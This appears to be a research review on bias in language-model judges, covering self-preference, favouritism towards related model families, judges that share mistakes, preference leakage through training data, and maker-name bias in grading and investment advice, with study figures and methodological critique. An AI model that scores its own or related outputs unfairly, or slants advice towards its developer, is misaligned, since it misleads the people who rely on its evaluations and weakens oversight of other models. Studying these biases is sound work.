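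One study gave nine open-weight judges the same IFEval criteria in each scoring format. Self-preference was clearly stronger in pairwise choices than with rubrics, and about the same with rubrics as with single scores. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking the whole list at once. Yes-or-no criteria therefore reduce the bias compared with pairwise choice but don't remove it, even when a program could settle every criterion.

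HealthBench is closer to what developers usually ask of judges. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, some of which cover matters of judgement such as tone. The researchers used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference label. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the reference did on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Five of the 12 judges scored themselves lower than the reference did.

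A bonus of 4.6 points could decide a close contest, but it wouldn't have changed first place here, because GPT-5 led the next model by eight points in the reference. Some of the bonus may also be deserved, since GPT-5 was not one of the five voters and its judgments may reflect merits that theirs did not. When the researchers compared only models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38. Qwen3-235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, which left no sign of self-preference in that model.

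### Image captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

The researchers averaged the scores for each pairing of judge and caption writer, then standardised the averages twice. They first gave every judge the same mean and spread, to remove differences in leniency, and then did the same for every caption writer, to remove differences in average caption quality. The resulting score measures, in standard deviations, how much higher a judge rates its own captions than the other judges do.

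All 12 models had bias scores above zero, both with and without the human reference captions. With the captions, scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The captions did not reliably make judges fairer. GPT-4o's score was lower with them (0.55, compared with 1.08 without), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's was higher (2.64, compared with 1.84).

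This is the most uniform result of the three studies, but it is hard to tell from it how large the bias is in practice. The scores are in standard deviations, which depend on how much the 12 judges disagree, so if they nearly agree about a model's captions, a tiny bonus that the model gives itself can produce a high score. The highest possible score with 12 judges is a little above 3, so InternVL's result mainly shows that almost no other judge rated its captions as highly.

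Koyama and colleagues also did not collect human ratings of these captions, so the measure shows disagreement with other models rather than error. In one example that does show an error, Gemini described pieces of wood as beehives, added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, and gave the caption full marks. That could be self-preference, or Gemini may have misread the image in the same way when it wrote the caption and when it scored it.

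### When people compete with machines

Judges also choose between text by people and text by machines. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this in recruitment, where applicants use language models to improve their CVs and employers use them to screen applications. Nine models each wrote new opening summaries for 2,245 CVs that job seekers had written before language models were widely used, basing each summary on the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, seeing only the two summaries.

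Xu, Li and Jiang measure the bias as the gap between two selection rates. GPT-4o chose its own summary about 99% of the time and the other summary about 1% of the time, a gap of 97.6 percentage points. After they adjusted for features of the text that might reflect quality, including length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV, the gap fell to 81.9 points, or about 91% to 9%. The other large models had adjusted gaps of 67 to 79 points. When the models only polished the original summary instead of writing a new one, GPT-4o's adjusted gap was 48.7 points.

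Text features are a rough substitute for quality, so 18 people also compared summaries, with three people for each pairing and 30 pairs per person. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each consistently chose their own summary over the original even where the human raters preferred the original. Better writing, as these raters judged it, therefore can't explain the whole gap.

The results change when models wrote both summaries. After the adjustment for text features, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12.0 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o, however, favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 17.9 points, and Llama showed little preference either way. With the human ratings as the reference, no model showed significant self-preference against another model. But the sample was too small to exclude a moderate effect. For example, the estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was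 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

Most of GPT-4o's large gap looks like a preference for machine-written text in general rather than for its own writing, since GPT-4o prefers DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. A judge picked four of ten CVs, which included a human-written and a judge-written version for each of five candidates. With no bias, each kind would fill two places on average. Across three judges, the judge-written versions had an advantage of 23 to 60 percentage points, with the largest gaps in jobs such as sales and accounting. The researchers describe these versions as "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist, but the figures are differences between percentages. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means 80% of the places against 20%, or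 four times as many. The simulation included no CVs by other models, so it doesn't show that an applicant needs to use the same model as the employer.

### Whether the machine text was simply better

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested the wider preference directly and found that language models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than people did. An earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), used 109 products from a shopping site and 100 scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote new product descriptions and abstracts, and several models then chose between the machine-written and human-written versions, shown in both orders. Research assistants chose between similar pairs without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose GPT-4's text. The models' product figures come from one of the two writing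 prompts, and the human figures leave out answers of "no preference".

| Who chose | GPT-4's product descriptions | GPT-4's abstracts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human raters | 30% | 65% |

The preference extends beyond a model's own text. Mixtral chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's descriptions over human text 89% of the time, compared with 74% for its own.

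Human raters preferred the human-written product descriptions by more than two to one, so it is hard to argue that the machine text was simply better. For abstracts, people preferred GPT-4's version, as the models did, and much of the models' preference may have been deserved. Laurito and colleagues draw the same distinction and call the result for abstracts inconclusive. They add that both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so differences in the prose were not a good reason to recommend one item over the other.

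The human comparison is only a rough check, because the raters were a few research assistants rather than shoppers. They were also asked which description they preferred, while the models had to recommend a product. Still, the product result agrees with the CV study, in which the models' choices differed from the human raters' judgments in the same direction.

### Whether stronger models are more biased

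Some results, including those of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues and the matched-answer results on MMLU, suggest that stronger models are more biased. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 had both the highest LiveCodeBench score and the strongest self-preference. If this pattern were reliable, replacing a judge with a stronger model would make the problem worse.

Comparisons within model families give a mixed picture, however. The table puts a smaller model next to a larger one from the same family.

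| Study and task | Unit | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yang and colleagues, equal-quality answers | Points | Gemma 3 12B: 18.1 | Gemma 3 27B: 15.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, equal-quality answers | Points | Llama 3.1 8B: −6.0 | Llama 3.3 70B: −15.1 |
| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Ratio | Qwen3 4B: 2.2 | Qwen3 235B: 0.8 |
| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval | Ratio | Qwen3 4B: 1.1 | Qwen3 235B: 1.3 |
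| Xu, Li and Jiang, own against human text | Points | Llama 3.2 3B: 11.6 | Llama 3.3 70B: 78.9 |

Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 with the same number of parameters differed widely in bias, at 2.4 points for the March 2025 version and 22.6 for V3.2, so something other than size must matter. In the caption study, InternVL2.5-8B, a small model, had the highest score, while GPT-4o had one of the lowest.

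Part of the disagreement again comes from what each study counts. Measures that count only failures, like those of Wei-Lin Chen and of Pombal, tend to make strong models look biased. The trend disappears in comparisons between equally good answers, which include many cases where the judge made no mistake.

A low bias in a weak model may only mean that the model can't judge. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no bias in Yang and colleagues' study, but it picked its own answer in both orders in just 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was equally low. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order in which the answers appeared. A model needs some consistency before it can show a preference, which may explain why bias rises between very small and medium-sized models in some studies. Bias doesn't rise steadily beyond that size in these results.

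Extra reasoning, another way to make a judge stronger, also gave mixed results. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to low, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56, although the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5's ratio showed no trend across effort levels. None of these studies tested a judge newer than 2025, so the question is open for the strongest models of late 2026.

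### Favouring the maker's name

A model can also favour the company that made it, a separate behaviour that depends on a name and not on the text. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The preference can also affect advice. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

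## Preference for related and similar models

Many evaluations guard against self-preference by not letting a model judge its own answers. This may remove only part of the bias, because a judge can also favour models from its own developer, models that make the same mistakes it does, and models trained on text it wrote.

### Four families judging one another

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured *family preference*, a judge's extra support for answers from models in its own developer line. They used four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, giving six pairs per prompt. The judges, one from each family, had written none of the answers. Each judge read every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

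The models are small and all date from 2024. The main judges have between 27 and 72 billion parameters. The experiment included no commercial models and no tasks with checkable answers, such as maths or code.

An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge chose the other answer both times, and 0.5 if the choice changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's answers. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

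### Same judge or same candidate

A *same-judge comparison* subtracts a judge's average support for other families from its support for its own. The Qwen judge's support was 0.620 for Qwen and averaged 0.460 for the other families, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge's support was 0.497 for Yi and averaged 0.501 for the others, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased towards its own family and the Yi judge looks fair.

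However, the panel rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Even a fair judge would have supported Qwen more than the others, and a biased Yi judge might only have raised its own family's weak answers to an average rating. Across the four families, the same-judge figure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measured quality.

The *same-candidate comparison* keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620, compared with an average of 0.544 from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, compared with an average of 0.421 from the other three. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 0.076.

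| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Same-judge comparison | Same-candidate comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The algebra shows where the error comes from. A judge's support for a family has three parts:

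support = 0.5 + strength of the family's answers + affinity between this judge and this family

Strength is measured against the average family, and affinity is whatever the first two parts leave unexplained. The two comparisons then work out as:

- same-judge comparison = 4/3 × (strength + affinity for its own family)
- same-candidate comparison = 4/3 × affinity for its own family

The factor of 4/3 arises because strengths and affinities each sum to zero, so the other three values average minus one-third of the first. Strength contributed 0.084 to Qwen's same-judge figure and −0.080 to Yi's.

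Averaged over all four families, differences in strength cancel out and both comparisons give the same result. Judges supported their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

The same-candidate comparison also has a weakness, because a judge can only give one family more support by giving the others less. If the Llama judge were fair and the other three judges each favoured their own families, those three would give Llama's answers less support, and the Llama judge would appear to favour Llama by comparison. If they took support equally from all their rivals, the fair judge would show a lift about a quarter as large as theirs. This effect could account for about 0.02 of Llama's 0.034, so the evidence of bias is weaker for Llama than for the other three.

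### Checks on the 6.7 points

A judge might also favour its own family's outputs for good reasons that the other judges' verdicts don't reflect. To test this, Awuni and colleagues asked three people with graduate training in language processing to compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one rater under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (66.5%), with a Cohen's κ of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

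The researchers then ran a regression on 248 of those pairs, with and without the human verdict. The coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 without it and 0.382 with it, so the raters' judgements of quality did not explain the effect. But the raters agreed only modestly, and the regression left out the pairs on which they disagreed, probably the closest comparisons. In the full data, controls for answer strength, length and similarity of style also left the coefficient largely unchanged.

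Awuni and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller models of each family, most with 8 or 9 billion parameters, at higher numerical precision. The overall lift was 6.6 points, but only Gemma and Yi individually showed a lift clearly above zero. The smaller and larger judges read the same answers, one per family for each prompt, so one of the two runs may include models judging their own text.

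The size of the effect depends on the set-up. It falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and to 3.9 on prompts from WildBench, a set of real user requests. Across 72 variations in tie handling, prompts and judge size, it ranges from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

### Verdicts that depend on order

Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

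Random error alone can't produce rates that high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than 50%, the rate for coin flips, so a higher rate means that position influences the verdict. If position alone explained Gemma's result, its judge would pick the first answer about 88% of the time.

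Scoring a reversed pair as 0.5 cancels this position bias, but it also discards any family preference in that pair. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts. This isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a different mix, with many more from the Qwen judge than from Gemma, but it suggests that inconsistent verdicts can mask a good deal of favouritism.

### Familiar text and changes of panel

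The team also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the judge's own family's answers. Those answers therefore had lower perplexity, which is one proposed explanation for self-preference.

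Adding this familiarity to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. The drop does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because other factors, such as shared training data, could both make a text more predictable to a judge and lead the judge to prefer it. Coefficients in this type of regression can also change when a new variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the original effect.

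Awuni and colleagues also compared different panels of judges. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these changes are due to favouritism, since replacing any judge alters some verdicts. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. An all-Gemma panel differed in 58.3% of cases, largely because of Gemma's position bias.

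### Family preference in newer judges

Most evidence on newer models comes from checks that researchers made in the course of other work. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They checked whether judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than human annotators and unrelated judges did. Nine of the 12 related pairings of judge and writer showed this preference, especially in verdicts on naturalness and overall quality.

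In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored AI agents on a seven-point scale. The Claude judge gave higher marks than the GPT judge, and its margin was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. This comparison removes a constant difference in leniency, but with only two judges, it can't show which one is biased. A judge that used a wider range of marks would also produce this difference if the Claude agents were better. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

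Some results described as family preference could be ordinary self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found that the odds of a judge rating an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from the judge's own family. But the only model tested from each judge's family was the judge itself.

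Other checks found little or no favouritism towards a judge's own model or family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower than other judges did for the same candidates. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges of explanations by both models. On one measure, each judge gave its own model a higher score than the other judge did. On the second, the Gemini judge gave both models higher scores than the GPT judge did, and the difference was slightly larger for GPT.

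*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight judges on feedback for dental hygiene students. Two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from IBM's Granite family, wrote the feedback. A larger judge from each family scored it on seven measures, and a Gemma judge was the neutral control. None of the 14 comparisons showed a significant preference for the judge's own family. On correctness, the Qwen judge favoured the Granite model significantly more than the control did.

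This is weak evidence that the preference has disappeared, because the test used only 200 answers per model and many scores were close to the maximum. The team had also trained both writers on text by Claude, which may have removed some of their family style.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A shared developer is only a rough guide to how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, has the form:

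similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples from the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. The formula corrects for the fact that two accurate models often agree just because both are right.

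For example, suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 80% on questions with five options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 1% of the time, for a total of 65%. If the models agree 72% of the time, their similarity is (0.72 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.20. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and the maximum is 1.

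Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated similarity from multiple-choice answers, then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to the same questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more capable models were also more similar to the judges. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still significant for each. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

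Goel and colleagues call a judge's preference for similar models "affinity bias", by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge accepts the wrong answers it would have given itself. This explanation also applies to harmful self-preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the effect by using a judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge then overrates weaker models that share its mistakes, especially those from the same provider, and underrates stronger models that correctly answer questions it gets wrong.

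Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied shared failures among 18 models from six families, using three of the models, including GPT-5, as judges. A judge's approvals were less reliable for models that failed the same easy questions as the judge (a correlation of 0.51) or chose the same wrong options (0.52). The plain correlation between two models' results was almost unrelated to this unreliability. Differences in ability may explain part of the result, because weaker models give more wrong answers, so approvals of them contain more errors anyway.

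Both studies suggest that a judge from another developer may not be independent. Kuai and colleagues found that the failures of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped significantly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on a preference benchmark, compared with 0.40 between Gemini judges. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. These findings don't prove that similarity causes higher scores, because nobody has made a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same.

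### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to a model through its training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own answers or those of a related model. They call this *preference leakage*, because the judge's preferences reach the student through the training text. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

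- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training of the same model or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, called a student, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions without instruction training to avoid style picked up from other models. The three original models then judged pairs of students by their answers to two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

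The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two relative differences, 18.4%. In absolute terms, the judges' win rates for each student differ by 18.3 percentage points.

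| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in this table involves Gemini. Gemini may have an unusually strong bias, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student much. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how far two judges disagree. A comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions gives some support to the first explanation, since Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

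Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance setting, one student was trained on the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second student. The judge's preference for the second student was almost as strong as for a student trained directly on its answers. The preference was much weaker when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the training data, as when GPT-4 Turbo judged a student of GPT-4o. The lowest score came from two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which may have been worse at telling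 the students apart.

The score also varied with the training method. It was 23.6% when students learned to imitate the judge's answers, but only 5.2% when they learned from its choices between pairs of answers. It was −2.7% when students had no training and just saw four of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt. When the researchers mixed in text from people or other models, the score rose with the share written by the judge, and there was no clear threshold below which it vanished.

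The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers: when asked to identify them, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The answers still carried detectable traces of their source, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features lowered the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. This suggests that style and formatting cause part of the preference, although the rewriting model may also have changed the quality of the answers.

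DeShong and colleagues looked for leakage in newer models, using two dental coaching models trained on data written by Claude Sonnet 5. They tested whether a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge became more generous, relative to GPT-6.1 Sol, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. Of 14 comparisons, three moved significantly in the expected direction and six in the opposite direction. No measure showed the expected change in both models. But the test could easily have missed leakage, because Claude wrote all of even the smallest training set and the preference may already have been present at that size.

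## Why models favour their own text

In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured models trained on the judges' own answers, but did little better than guessing when asked to identify those models' answers. A judge therefore doesn't have to recognise a text to favour it. Recognition could still add to the bias when the judge wrote the text, and it was the first explanation researchers tested in detail.

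### Self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarise 1,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum. Both collections also contain summaries written by people. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave its own summary, which produced a preference score and a recognition score for each model.

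Self-recognition here means only that a model answers questions about authorship accurately, which doesn't require a concept of self. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition accuracy, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

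A trend like this doesn't prove that recognition causes preference, so the team looked for other explanations. Training might have improved the models' summaries and so justified the higher preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training. The team also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

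The team took the result of the unrelated tasks as support for its hypothesis. But if training a model to count vowels changes recognition and preference together, a third factor may be driving both. One candidate is position bias. Before training, Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%. A judge that chooses mostly by position scores near 0.5 on both measures, and any training that makes it compare the texts allows both scores to move. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't fully establish the causal claim.

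They also checked, pair by pair, whether a model preferred the same summaries that it recognised as its own. After training on 500 XSum articles, the rank correlation between preference and recognition on XSum rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

A more serious objection is that the experiment didn't measure which summary was better. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their matched control to summaries from the same two collections, and the self-preference disappeared. GPT-3.5 voted for its own inferior summaries 22.2 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries on CNN/DailyMail, and 19.8 points less often on XSum. GPT-4 also voted for its own less often. Differences in quality may explain why the models voted against their own summaries, but the results leave little evidence of a self-preference in those models that recognition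 could explain. Roytburg and colleagues didn't repeat the extra training, so the trend among the trained models still needs an explanation.

Newer evidence for recognition comes from code. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each of their own outputs, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for "yes" and "no" answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the difference was small (1.16 against 1.09) and the confidence intervals overlapped. The code result fits self-recognition, but judges may instead be more likely to claim a program because they find nothing wrong with it.

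### Familiar text

The main rival to self-recognition is familiarity, which researchers usually measure with perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

For a text of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the inverse probabilities is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is its cube root, 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfectly predictable text would have a perplexity of 1.

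A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. The text also tends to have low perplexity for models with similar training, because they assign similar probabilities. If judges favour such familiar text, then self-preference, family preference and preference leakage could all be the same effect at different strengths. This fits the finding by Awuni and colleagues that controlling for familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%. It also fits *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which judges favoured their family's answers about as much as their own. Self-recognition doesn't predict favour towards related models unless the judge mistakes their text for its own.

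Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested familiarity on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. They first measured the self-preference of eight judges as follows:

bias = agreement with people when people preferred the judge's answer − agreement with people when they preferred the other answer

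GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.4% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models. The gap may overstate the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. The remaining 278 could include many pairs of similar quality, where a judge would often disagree with people anyway.

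To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair. They grouped pairs with similar differences and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four judges (two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and OASST-Pythia-12B) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers concluded that familiarity, not authorship, explains the preference.

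However, they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the test excluded the judge with the strongest self-preference. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured familiar text more than people did, but the collection had no human votes on those models' answers, so this additional test couldn't show how the Llama models treat their own text. OASST-Pythia-12B also fits the theory poorly, because it favoured familiar text more than people did but had a slightly negative self-preference score.

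People also preferred low-perplexity answers to some extent, which is reasonable because garbled or irrelevant text is hard to predict. A judge's preference for familiar text is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the quality of the answer justifies.

### Style and training data

A judge may also reward a writing style that it uses itself. In one example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 might rate such caveats highly regardless of their source.

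To test the effect of style, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DBG score, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They also removed DeepSeek from the reference panel. The table shows the DBG scores, in percentage points, before and after rewriting.

| Judge | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
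| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The scores fell in every case, most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B, but none reached zero. The researchers attribute the remainder to content. To check that the rewriting had preserved meaning, they plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after and found that the two sets largely overlapped. This coarse check could miss a corrected fact or a dropped step. If the rewriting made the answers more equal in quality, that would also affect the DBG score.

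Even a perfect rewrite by another model wouldn't show that style itself is the cause. Rewriting an answer makes it harder for the model that wrote it to recognise, and probably less familiar to that model, so all three explanations predict a lower score.

The same team tested whether shared training data would reduce self-preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations from UltraChat-200k. The two models then had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points when judging their own answers against each other's. For comparison, the paper reports two pairs of scores for the standard instruction-trained versions, 10.5 and 2.1 in one sentence and 6.1 and 7.6 in another, but the first pair probably belongs to the versions without instruction training.

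Both scores fell in both comparisons. The researchers suggest that training on shared data makes the models' answers, and their standards as judges, more alike. If so, the scores may have fallen because the answers differed less, and each model may still respond just as strongly to its own style.

They also examined attention scores, which control how much each part of the input affects a model's calculations. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version each gave its own answers more attention than the other version did. This may partly explain why models favour their own text, but a judge could also attend closely to an answer because it contains a mistake.

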